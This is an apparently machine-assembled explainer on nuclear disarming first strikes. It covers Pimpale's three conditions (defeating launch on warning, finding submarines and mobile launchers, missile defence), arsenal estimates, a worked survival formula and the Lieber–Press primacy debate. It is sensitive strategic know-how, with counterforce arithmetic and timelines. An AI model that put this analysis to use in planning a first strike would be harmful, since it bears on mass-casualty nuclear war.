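# Disarming first strikes and decisive strategic advantage: the three conditions and what AI could change

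## What a disarming first strike is and what has prevented one

A disarming first strike, also called a splendid first strike, is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. No state has attempted one, but the possibility has shaped nuclear arsenals since the 1950s. Governments bury missiles under concrete, send them to sea in submarines and drive them around on trucks, largely so that no enemy can be sure of destroying them all. The subject has drawn new attention because some analysts think a large lead in artificial intelligence could overcome those precautions. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale argues that a state with such a lead might keep its rival from launching in time, find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down any surviving missiles.

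### Counterforce, retaliation and deterrence

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons and whatever supports them, while a countervalue attack targets cities and industry. Counterforce planning is routine among the large nuclear powers. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that American targeting has typically focused on nuclear and other military sites. A state might plan counterforce attacks only to limit the damage it would suffer in a war already under way. A disarming strike is the extreme form of counterforce attack, in which the attacker has to destroy nearly every target.

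The obstacle to a disarming first strike is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating effect after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making the likely penalty outweigh the gain. If two states can each inflict unacceptable damage after being hit, neither can attack the other without inviting its own ruin, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction.

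Deterrence depends on the residual force, meaning the warheads a state can still launch after a first strike, and does not require equal arsenals. A small arsenal that is hard to find may leave more warheads than a large one parked in the open. The amount of damage that counts as unacceptable is not fixed either. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer treatment of the same argument, lists the attacker's willingness to lose a city or two among the factors that decide whether a strike could succeed.

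Decisive strategic advantage is a broader idea from outside nuclear strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In Pimpale's nuclear version, a state would have such an advantage if it could incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

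Ordinary military superiority falls well short of that. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview, gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy argued that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons than on who cares more and will run the greater risk. A state that could disarm its rival would no longer be constrained by the threat of nuclear escalation.

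To be decisive in Bostrom's sense, however, a first strike would have to disarm more than one rival. An American strike that eliminated every Chinese warhead would leave Russia's arsenal, and a Chinese strike that disarmed the United States would leave the arsenals of its allies Britain and France. The ability to disarm only one opponent would still be an enormous advantage over that opponent.

In the 1950s, the United States came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union with a first strike, but it never launched one. The Soviet Union later built larger and better-protected arsenals, which ended that advantage.

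### How each kind of force survives

Most nuclear powers that can afford it spread their weapons across land, sea and air, an arrangement called the triad. Each part survives attack in a different way, so a method that works against one does little against the others.

**Silos.** A missile silo is an underground launch tube with a heavy lid. Satellites can photograph its construction, so its location is known. Silos survive partly because they are hardened, and Pimpale writes that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Silo missiles can also be fired before they are hit, because they have the quickest reaction time of any nuclear force and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. This makes them the natural choice for launch on warning, which means firing back on sensor evidence of an attack before the first warhead lands.

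Silos also protect the rest of the force because an attacker would have to use many warheads to destroy them. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues for keeping American land-based missiles on these grounds, since without them an enemy might be tempted to destroy the bombers and submarines in their bases with relatively few weapons. The arithmetic is sound, but it implies that the silos are there to draw fire. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that even an improved missile would not reduce the vulnerability of silos or the difficulties of launching on warning.

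**Submarines.** Missile submarines are nuclear-powered boats that carry nuclear ballistic missiles and rely on staying hidden. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, and designers have worked for decades to make the boats quiet. Specialists generally regard submarines on patrol as the part of the triad most likely to survive a first strike, but submarines in port have none of this protection.

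Some submarines are easier to detect than others. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats of China's current class were two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest Russian or American ones, though later boats are probably quieter. They expect China to keep its submarines in a bastion during a war, a sea area near home shores where its own ships and aircraft can protect them. Staying there limits which targets their missiles can hit. China's newest submarine-launched missile flies roughly 10,000 kilometres, enough to hit the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters but not from the South China Sea, where the fleet has its main base.

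**Mobile launchers** are large vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. They too survive by concealment, moving between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges or sheltering under nets. Russia and China rely on them heavily. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on the roads. Mobile launchers have little of a silo's protection, so an enemy who knows where one is can easily destroy it.

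China's DF-26 missile complicates a first strike because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It is road-mobile and has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam but not the American mainland. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 300 launchers for it but only about 100 nuclear warheads assigned to them. An attacker unable to tell which launchers had the nuclear warheads would have to worry about all 300.

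**Bombers.** A bomber on the ground is easy to destroy, and the location of its airfield is known. It survives by taking off on warning, and unlike a missile it can turn back. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers on what the Heritage Foundation calls day-to-day strip alert, ready to take off at once. Today, neither American nor Russian bombers normally carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drone strikes on five Russian air bases in June 2025 showed the danger of leaving aircraft in the open. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that satellite images showed seven Tu-95 strategic bombers destroyed. Russia has since dispersed much of its fleet of newer Tu-160s.

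### The American, Russian and Chinese arsenals in 2026

The best public figures come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series of estimates by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The three surveys by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues cited above are its 2026 editions. The silo and mobile-launcher totals below for Russia and China are sums of entries in the tables of Kristensen and colleagues' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

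| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Warheads deployed in peacetime | about 1,770 (48%) | about 1,796 (41%) | about 34 (5%) |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 450, of which 400 hold missiles | 126 | 343, many not yet loaded |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | none | 198 | 132 |
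| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | about 60 | about 60 | about 20 |

"Deployed" here covers warheads on missiles and weapons at bomber bases that crews could load quickly. For the United States, it also includes about 100 bombs in Europe. The rest of each stockpile is in storage. The table excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which the United States and Russia each have more than 1,000.

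The United States deploys about 970 warheads on submarines and 400 on land-based missiles, while Russia deploys about 704 on submarines and 892 on land-based missiles. An attacker would therefore face a different problem in each country. Most deployed American warheads are on submarines, which depend on staying hidden at sea. Russia has more warheads on land than at sea, and its mobile launchers outnumber its silos.

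These figures are less certain than they look. Until 2023 the United States and Russia exchanged data under the New START treaty, which capped their deployed long-range weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the US count under the treaty as 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023. That is lower than the Notebook's figure mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out the bombs in Europe. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia has said it will keep to the limits for now, but outsiders no longer have the data to check. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that it is closer to 4,400.

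China is the hardest case because it publishes no figures and its force is changing fastest. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon told Congress that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, growing more slowly than before, but that China was on track for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Earlier American forecasts give some reason for caution. Kristensen and colleagues recall that a 1999 Defense Intelligence Agency study projected more than 460 Chinese weapons by 2020, while the Pentagon's own estimate for that year was in the low 200s. They consider the current projection feasible, but say it depends on how many silos China fills and how many warheads it puts on each missile.

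The largest open question is how many of China's new silos contain missiles. China has built 320 silos since 2020 in three desert fields, deeper inside the country than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases. Within each field, the silos are about three kilometres apart. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images from several companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they note that this does not prove that none took place. The Pentagon also counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, so some silos are presumably empty. An empty silo still offers some protection if the attacker cannot tell that it is empty.

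Analysts disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear force. Many in Washington think it is sprinting toward parity with the United States. Zhang, drawing on Chinese sources, finds that the expansion follows a long-standing practice in which China's leaders size the force according to who they think the main adversary is. Kristensen and colleagues list several likely motives, including protecting China's ability to retaliate after a first strike and overcoming missile defences. On that reading, the silo fields are in part a response to the threat of a disarming strike.

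### Why alert level matters

The same arsenal can be easy or very hard to destroy, depending on its alert level. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons are in places an opponent already knows: silos, submarine piers, airfields, storage bunkers and the garrisons where, according to Pimpale, Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers. When a government fears war, it can raise its alert level by sending submarines to sea, moving mobile launchers out of their garrisons, and arming bombers and preparing them for take-off.

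Even in peacetime, though, Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high operational alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. Russia's silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten of the 14 American ballistic missile submarines are at sea at any one time, with four or five on "hard alert" in their patrol areas and the others able to reach full alert in hours or days. Each carries about 90 warheads on average. If an attacker destroyed every fixed American site in peacetime, roughly 700 to 900 warheads would remain at sea.

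The same calculation gives a very different result for China. The Pentagon describes Chinese submarine patrols as "near-continuous", which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that at least one boat goes out intermittently. They count 12 warheads per boat, one for each missile. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six boats in port or at the shipyard. Some American officials have said privately that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but this is unconfirmed.

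China stores nearly all its land-based warheads apart from their missiles, under the control of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party leadership commands the armed forces. China's report to the April 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty describes a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, which the commission raises when the country is under nuclear threat. Outside analysts describe six stages of alert, from everyday readiness to the formal launch order. The Pentagon reports drills in which a missile battalion has to be ready to fire rapidly, which suggests that some units are kept closer to launch than the rest. Corruption purges in the missile force may have made the leadership more reluctant to hand over warheads in peacetime.

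This posture guards well against accident and unauthorised use, but retaliation takes time, because a launcher that survives an attack can be used only if a warhead also survives and reaches it. Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless write that, with launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas, it is impossible even for a large nuclear power to prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles. That judgement fits the weapons and sensors states have today. It applies less clearly to an attacker with much better means of finding targets, and "at least some missiles" may not be enough if the attacker also has a strong missile defence.

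Dispersal also helps bombers. Since 2019, American crews have practised for a crisis by spreading out to more small airfields, including some in Canada, so that an enemy would have many more places to hit. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not help if the enemy has enough long-range weapons to strike all the airfields or can find the aircraft faster than they can get away.

Pimpale concludes that a disarming strike would be most feasible in peacetime and without warning, when a handful of submarines would be the only targets in unknown locations. Kristensen and colleagues, writing about China, think an attack without warning is unlikely. They expect one to follow a period of rising tension and perhaps conventional fighting, which would give China time to join its warheads to its missiles. The two views are compatible, since Pimpale is asking which attack would be easiest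 and Kristensen and colleagues which is most probable. But a government is most likely to want to disarm its rival during a serious crisis, when the rival would also send its submarines to sea and its launchers out of their garrisons, making them harder to find.

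## The three conditions and why failing one defeats the strike

Even a surprise attack in peacetime could miss the few submarines at sea and any missiles launched before their silos were hit. Because of these survivors, Pimpale argues that no single breakthrough would produce a decisive strategic advantage, and that three things would have to become practical at the same time.

### Pimpale's argument step by step

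1. An attacker can destroy weapons at fixed sites, above all missiles in silos, provided they have not already left. It therefore has to degrade the rival's launch on warning, or delay it long enough to prevent an orderly retaliatory launch.
2. The attacker also has to find, suppress or otherwise neutralise most of the forces built to survive such an attack. That always means missile submarines, and it means mobile launchers too once they have left their garrisons.
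3. Some weapons will escape both efforts. There must be few enough of them for missile defence to absorb.
4. If one state can do all three together, its rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate.
5. A large lead in AI could make all three cheap enough, and quick enough to build, before the rival adapts.

The first four steps concern nuclear forces and would hold whatever technology the attacker used. Only the fifth involves AI. Pimpale leaves open whether AI can speed up the mass production of military hardware as well as its design, so a reader could accept the first four steps and doubt the fifth.

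Pimpale considers degrading launch on warning the most mature part of the scheme and the part that depends least on AI, but he calls it "necessary rather than sufficient" for a disarming strike. Launch on warning mainly protects silos, so a state that defeated it could still face retaliation from a submarine at sea hours or days later.

His shorter article of June 2026 lists six requirements instead of three conditions. They correspond as follows:

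| Requirement in the June 2026 article | Place among the three conditions |
|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | First condition |
| Destroy all silos | Part of the first condition |
| Locate and destroy missile submarines | Second condition |
| Locate and destroy mobile launchers | Second condition |
| Defend against surviving missiles | Third condition |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Left out |

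The nuclear taboo is leaders' strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale's longer treatment discusses it under precision, because more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians. Fewer civilian deaths would make a strike easier to contemplate but no more likely to work. It is therefore consistent to leave the taboo out of the three conditions, which describe what would make a strike succeed, not whether a government would order one.

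Including the silos in the first condition has the drawback of combining two separate tasks. An attacker has to stop the missiles from launching and also hit each silo hard enough to destroy it. Neither list includes bombers.

The two versions also differ on how thorough the attack must be. Pimpale's June article first says the attacker must destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons, then allows that a stronger missile defence would permit a less thorough strike. The longer treatment requires destroying only "most" of the survivable forces. This wording is more careful and makes the outcome depend on how the three conditions combine. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, by contrast, list three separate routes to undermining retaliation.

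### A worked example

Take an invented state with 300 warheads in silos, six missile submarines carrying 64 warheads each, and 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each. That makes 784 warheads. After an attack, the number it can still launch is its residual force, R:

R = S·f + B·w·(1 − p) + M·m·(1 − r)

The number that get past missile defence and arrive, A, is:

A = R·(1 − q)

The letters stand for the following:

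- S is the number of warheads in silos, and f is the fraction of them that launch before the attack reaches them.
- B is the number of missile submarines, w is the number of warheads on each, and p is the fraction of the submarines that the attacker destroys.
- M is the number of mobile launchers, m is the number of warheads on each, and r is the fraction of the launchers that the attacker destroys.
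- q is the fraction of launched warheads that missile defence intercepts. The leakage is 1 − q.

The formula leaves out bombers and counts every silo warhead that fails to launch in time as destroyed.

Suppose the attack goes extremely well. Only 2% of the silo warheads escape (f = 0.02), the attacker destroys 95% of the submarines and of the mobile launchers (p = r = 0.95), and missile defence stops 90% of the warheads the rival launches (q = 0.9). The last figure is generous, since Pimpale gives a current American interceptor a 55% chance of success. The rival launches about 30 warheads, with 6 from silos, about 19 from submarines and 5 from mobile launchers, and about 3 of them reach their targets.

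The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Case | Warheads launched | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions met | about 30 | about 3 |
| Half the silo warheads launch in time (f = 0.5) | about 174 | about 17 |
| Half the submarines survive (p = 0.5) | about 203 | about 20 |
| Half the mobile launchers survive (r = 0.5) | about 75 | about 8 |
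| No missile defence (q = 0) | about 30 | about 30 |

Doing better elsewhere does little to make up for such a failure. If half the silo warheads launch, an attacker that destroyed every submarine and mobile launcher would still face 150 warheads, of which 15 would arrive. If half the submarines survive, an attacker that destroyed every warhead on land would still face 192 warheads, of which about 19 would arrive.

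Missile defence is a partial exception, because a defence that stopped every warhead (q = 1) would make the other two conditions unnecessary. Likewise, an attack that left no surviving warheads would make the defence unnecessary. All three are therefore needed because of practical limits, not logic. Without a successful first strike, a defence that intercepted 90% of warheads would let through about 78 of the 784, and Pimpale thinks an effective defence against an intact arsenal is implausible.

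### What the averages hide

The example's average of 19 surviving submarine warheads can never be the actual outcome, because each submarine either survives with all its warheads or sinks with them. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of the six boats, it has about a 74% chance (0.95 to the sixth power) of destroying them all. There is a 23% chance that exactly one boat escapes and a 3% chance that two or more do.

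Each submarine that survives adds 64 warheads to the retaliation. With average results on land, an attacker that destroyed all six submarines would face 11 warheads, and about one would arrive. If it missed one submarine, it would face 75, and seven or eight would arrive. The average of three arriving warheads matches neither outcome. If every launch and interception is also independent, the chance that no warhead arrives is only about one in four, even though every stage of the attack is at least 90% successful.

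To be confident of destroying several submarines, an attacker needs a very high chance of destroying each one. To be 99% sure of destroying all six, it would need a 99.8% chance against each. Against the eight to ten American submarines usually at sea, a 95% chance per boat would give a 60 to 66% chance of destroying them all. A defence that stopped 90% of warheads would let through about nine of the roughly 90 on each American boat that survived, and about one of the 12 on a Chinese boat.

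It is doubtful that the attacker's chances of finding each boat are independent. Suppose the attacker relies on one kind of sensor to find all six boats, and it works completely 95% of the time and fails completely the other 5%. The chance of destroying the whole fleet rises from 74% to 95%, but failure is much worse, because all 384 submarine warheads survive and about 40 arrive even if defences intercept 90% of them.

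### How the conditions affect one another

Success on one condition partly relaxes the demands on the others. Pimpale writes that missile defence can perform less well if the earlier steps succeed. In the example, an attacker willing to accept an average of one arriving warhead would need to intercept about 97% of the 30 warheads launched. If half the silo warheads escaped the first strike, it would need to intercept 99.4%. If it had already destroyed every submarine, it would need to intercept only 91%.

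This arithmetic still overstates the attacker's chances because it treats q as a constant. A real defence has a limited number of interceptors and becomes saturated once the incoming warheads outnumber those it can engage. Suppose the attacker's defence can engage 40 warheads and stops 90% of those. Three of the original 30 still arrive. But if the attacker misses one submarine, 75 warheads are launched and about 39 arrive, instead of the seven or eight expected with a constant q. If half the silo warheads are launched, about 138 arrive instead of 17. If half the submarines survive, about 167 arrive instead of 20. So a failure against the silos or submarines can cause the missile defence to fail as well.

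The rival's alert level also affects several terms at once. If the rival notices the preparations and raises its alert level, f rises while p and r fall, and the defence faces a much larger salvo than its builders planned for.

Pimpale's easiest case depends on surprise, but he also says that a large missile defence would be very hard to hide. Interceptors in orbit would be especially hard to disguise, and a rival that saw them going up would have years to react. Pimpale therefore distinguishes a covert path, which preserves surprise, from a public one, in which the leading state shows its superiority and hopes the rival will give way without a fight. Missile defence fits the public path better, but on that path the attacker has to find forces that the rival has had good reason to disperse.

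Success against submarines could also make mobile launchers harder to destroy. Pimpale expects a state that lost confidence in its submarines to keep its launchers on patrol by default. But the same satellites might help the attacker track both submarines and launchers, and disrupted communications could delay launch orders to both.

### The 2006 model of an American strike on Russia

Pimpale draws on two earlier studies by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The first was *The End of MAD?* (2006), where MAD stands for mutual assured destruction. In it, they argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy a rival's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. They gave three reasons: the American arsenal had steadily improved, Russia's had decayed since the Cold War, and China was modernising its force very slowly.

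To test the claim, they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia. They chose Russia because it was the most difficult case, although they believed the American improvements were aimed mainly at China. The modelled attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, with more than one warhead for each of the hardest targets. They assumed that Russia would be at its peacetime alert level, with submarines in port, bombers on a few airfields and mobile missiles in their garrisons. They also assumed that the United States could ready its forces unnoticed and that Russia would launch nothing before the first warheads landed.

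On those assumptions, Russia would probably lose its entire long-range retaliatory force. Lieber and Press varied the accuracy and reliability of the American weapons to test how much the result depended on them. They wrote that an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal would still probably fail. In a companion article in *Foreign Affairs*, they added that even a modest missile defence might stop the few warheads left, which is roughly Pimpale's third condition.

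In the formula's terms, the 2006 model set f at zero and p and r close to one, because every submarine and mobile launcher in it was in a known place. It tested whether American weapons were accurate and reliable enough to destroy fixed targets, which the formula leaves out. A positive result matters a good deal for silos, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker could meet Pimpale's second condition, because the model had no hidden forces to find.

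### The replies to the 2006 study

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, challenged the evidence within weeks in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (Podvig, 2006). He pointed out that a shrinking arsenal did not prove decay, because the United States had made similar cuts. Between 1990 and 2006 it went from 1,000 land-based missiles to 500 and from 33 missile submarines to 14. Russian missiles were past their original service lives, but successful tests of missiles that had spent 25 years in silos suggested that they still worked.

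Two of Podvig's objections bear on the conditions for a disarming strike. Lieber and Press had said that Russia's mobile missiles rarely patrolled, but Podvig replied that outsiders knew very little about patrol rates. There was some evidence that up to a quarter of the missiles were supposed to be in the field in peacetime, and he thought the true figure might be somewhat lower but was unlikely to be zero. He also thought the gaps in Russia's early-warning radar were less serious than Lieber and Press believed, and called an attack that Moscow would notice only when the warheads exploded "a theoretical construct".

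Lieber and Press replied in the comments below Podvig's post. Their claim about mobile missiles rested on interviews with a few experts, and was only that the whole force was sometimes in garrison. They noted that Podvig had himself modelled an attack with most of the mobile missiles in garrison. They also argued that even if Russia detected an attack, its leaders would have little time and distrusted their early-warning system too much to launch on its evidence. Neither side had good data on patrols, which matter because in the worked example, a quarter of the mobile launchers surviving in the field would mean 25 warheads instead of five.

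In an exchange of letters, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), the political scientist James Wirtz argued that the model's assumptions decided its result. Assuming that Russia cannot launch in time and that all its weapons are in known places amounts to assuming that a U.S. first strike would succeed. He also argued that motive and opportunity would rarely coincide, because a leader would be tempted to strike only in a crisis, when both sides would have put their forces on alert.

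Lieber and Press agreed that an attack without warning was very unlikely, but they thought vulnerability in peacetime still mattered because of how states would respond to it. In a crisis, a Chinese government that feared for its missiles would want to disperse them, and American officials might take this for preparation to attack and feel pressure to strike first. Russia and China might also build more weapons and keep them at higher alert. Blair and Chen (2006) made a related point in the journal *China Security*, calling primacy a double-edged sword that could bring advantage and disaster together.

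Wirtz's criticism of the assumptions is persuasive against Lieber and Press's main finding, that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. Lieber and Press replied that none of the letters disputed this finding. That is hard to reconcile with Wirtz's letter, in which he wrote that the finding did not correspond to reality because some chance of retaliation always remains. Their reply was stronger against his narrower suggestion that the attack would use up nearly the whole American arsenal and leave the United States weaker than Britain, France or China. They answered that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would remain available immediately, and over 1,000 would be operational within days.

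In another letter, Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough for deterrence, because he could hardly imagine a stake worth the loss of a major American city. By that standard, even the successful attack in the worked example fails, since it lets three warheads through on average. Lieber and Press replied that governments had accepted far greater losses in both world wars. They also noted that American leaders in the 1950s kept to a plan for a massive nuclear attack although they were never certain that the Soviet Union could not hit back. Those leaders changed the plan only when they expected some Soviet forces to survive and destroy several American cities.

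Sauer also expected neither Russia nor China to take significant countermeasures, because neither felt directly threatened, while Lieber and Press expected a vigorous Chinese response. China's new silo fields fit Lieber and Press's prediction better, although China probably had several motives for building them. The third letter-writer, Jeffrey Lantis of the College of Wooster, doubted that primacy was worth much, since it had not stopped Iran or North Korea from pursuing nuclear programmes. But Lieber and Press thought the American advantage had helped force Soviet retreats over Berlin and Cuba.

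Reactions in Russia were harsher. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators had dismissed the thesis as illogical, poor in its methods, and irresponsible because of its effect on relations with the United States. They also speculated about why the article had appeared.

### The 2017 argument about hidden and hardened weapons

The second study addressed what the 2006 model had assumed away. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was weakening states' ability to protect their arsenals even when they tried hard to do so. According to the abstract for a talk of the same title, better accuracy undermines hardening, which protects silos, and better remote sensing undermines concealment, which protects submarines and mobile launchers. The abstract attributes both improvements to the computer revolution.

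Accuracy matters so much because the radius within which an explosion can destroy a hardened target grows only with about the cube root of its power. An attacker that halves its typical miss distance can therefore use a warhead roughly one-eighth as powerful.

Smaller warheads would also kill fewer people. Wirtz cited an estimate that an attack on Soviet strategic forces with 4,108 warheads would kill or injure 25 million to 54 million people, and he put the toll of the 2006 scenario near the lower end. Much of the danger to civilians comes from fallout, radioactive debris that drifts downwind from explosions at ground level. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos in which the blasts killed 100,000 to 200,000 people and fallout killed 2.2 million to 14.9 million.

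Building on the 2017 article, Pimpale suggests that much more accurate weapons with very small warheads could reduce deaths to the tens of thousands. His reasoning is most convincing for silos, which are mostly far from large cities. An estimate for a whole attack would also have to include bomber bases, which are closer to large cities. In the 1986 simulation, the blasts at those bases alone killed between 4.2 and 6.7 million people.

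Lieber and Press concluded in 2017 that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal. Press had sounded more doubtful in 2006, when he wrote in the discussion with Podvig that the dangers of primacy probably outweighed its benefits for anyone who favoured a restrained American foreign policy.

A 2018 letter to the editor published by the American Physical Society argued that Lieber and Press had considered improvements in sensors but not in the means of evading them. States could diversify their weapons platforms, interfere electronically with sensor networks and attack satellites. Without a comparison of the two sides, the letter saw no reason to expect that sensors would prevail. It also called the claims Lieber and Press made about conventional weapons too broad, and asked for much stronger evidence that arms racing was "nearly inevitable".

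The objection applies to the worked example too. The values of p and r depend on what both sides do, so a better sensor raises them only until the rival counters it. Pimpale accepts that hiders can respond and that some experts expect submarines to keep their advantage. But he argues that a state with a large lead in AI could develop new ways of searching faster than its rival could develop new ways of hiding.

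## First condition: launch on warning must fail or come too late

A silo's location is fixed and known, so if the attacker's warheads are accurate enough, the defender can save the missile inside only by launching it before they arrive. The first condition therefore depends on how many minutes the defender needs to launch and how many it has.

### From detection to launch

Pimpale divides launch on warning into six steps that must happen in order. Sensors gather evidence of a large attack. Communication links carry the evidence to the country's leaders, who decide which country to strike and which plan to use. The order and its authorisation codes go out to the missile crews, the crews run the launch sequence, and the missiles have to fly far enough from their silos to escape the incoming warheads.

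Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust about a minute after launch. Ground-based radars pick up the warheads several minutes later, once they rise above the horizon, and track them well enough to confirm the attack and predict where they will land. American doctrine requires both kinds of evidence before a launch on warning, a rule called dual phenomenology, because a fault or natural event that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time.

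Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, set out how the process would run in the United States after the launch of an intercontinental missile:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust |
| 1 to 4 | Analysts work out the launch site, the type of missile and its path |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that a nuclear missile is heading for North America |
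| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10 | Radars detect the warheads and analysts confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president weighs the options with advisers |
| 30 | The warheads detonate |

That leaves about 13 minutes to send the order, launch the missiles and get them clear. The timeline does not give separate times for these steps, but if they took five minutes in total, to pick a figure for illustration, the process would have eight minutes to spare. If a delay at any point lasted longer than that, the country would lose most of its silo missiles, whether the cause was a late radar confirmation, a president who was hard to reach or an order that officers had to send twice.

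One order can launch the whole silo force, so probably either nearly all of its warheads escape or almost none do. The worked example set f, the fraction of silo warheads that escape, at 2%. In practice, this may mean a 2% chance that nearly all 300 warheads escape. If they did, a defence that stopped 90% of them would still let about 30 through.

Submarines at sea do not depend on these minutes. Bombers and garrisoned mobile launchers need warning to get away from their bases, but moving them does not commit a government to launching an attack.

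### Shorter flights

The timeline assumes a flight of 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres, which takes an intercontinental missile 30 to 35 minutes. Missiles fired between Russia and China would arrive much sooner. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American command and control, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for attacks by regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Pimpale says a missile launched from a submarine near the target country's coast would take ten minutes or less to arrive.

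In 2006, Lieber and Press expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to absorb a warning and choose a response. On those figures, a government could run out of time even if every sensor and radio worked. Pimpale's view that this condition depends least on AI rests largely on that comparison, because the submarines and missiles already exist.

But the 15-minute estimate applies to leaders taken by surprise. Wright and Fetter point out that in a crisis, a president could choose responses in advance or move to an aircraft or shelter likely to survive. The attacker would also have to bring a large force close to its rival without arousing suspicion. Pimpale calls detection arguably the biggest risk, since a rival that noticed would go on high alert even if it did not fire. He adds that preparations would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and that one leak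 could ruin them.

Wright and Fetter examined another way to shorten the warning, using weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit before coming down. The Soviet Union declared such a system operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982, and China tested something similar in 2021. They estimate that the time for deliberation and response would fall from about 20 minutes to about 10 if the United States recognised the launch for what it was. They think the United States could still launch, so an attacker could not be confident of preventing it.

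An attack that left less than ten minutes of total warning worries them more, because a president might not be able to order a response in time. They expect a state to consider such an attack only if it already thought an American nuclear strike was likely. They also argue that the United States can ensure such an attack would fail.

### What the three governments say they would do

The United States, Russia and China all have early-warning satellites and radars. To launch on warning, a country also needs missiles that can fire within minutes and leaders who can decide in time. Having this ability does not show that a government intends to use it, and the government may prefer to leave its intentions unclear.

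The United States has been wary of launch on warning from the start. Planners were considering it by 1959, but in 1960 the Planning Board of the National Security Council recommended waiting for a confirmed nuclear explosion. A 1981 Reagan administration directive, which Pimpale quotes, ruled out relying on an irrevocable launch in response to a warning. It called for bombers to be ready to take off, since they could be called back, and sought to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. In 1997, a senior official on President Clinton's National Security Council said the policy was to confirm an attack by "actual detonations" before retaliating.

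Pimpale infers that the United States very probably still has this policy. Hays, more cautiously, writes that it is unclear whether American plans centre on launching once a large attack is certain, waiting for the first explosions, or waiting until the attack is over. The plans contain elements of all three, and the ambiguity is deliberate. According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine keeps the option of launching silo missiles on warning if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Hays's reading seems safer, because we cannot tell from a statement made in 1997 whether a president would use that option today.

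A country that waited for the first explosion before launching would not necessarily lose all its silo-based missiles. The attacker's warheads would not all land at the same moment, so some missiles might still launch between the first explosion and the last.

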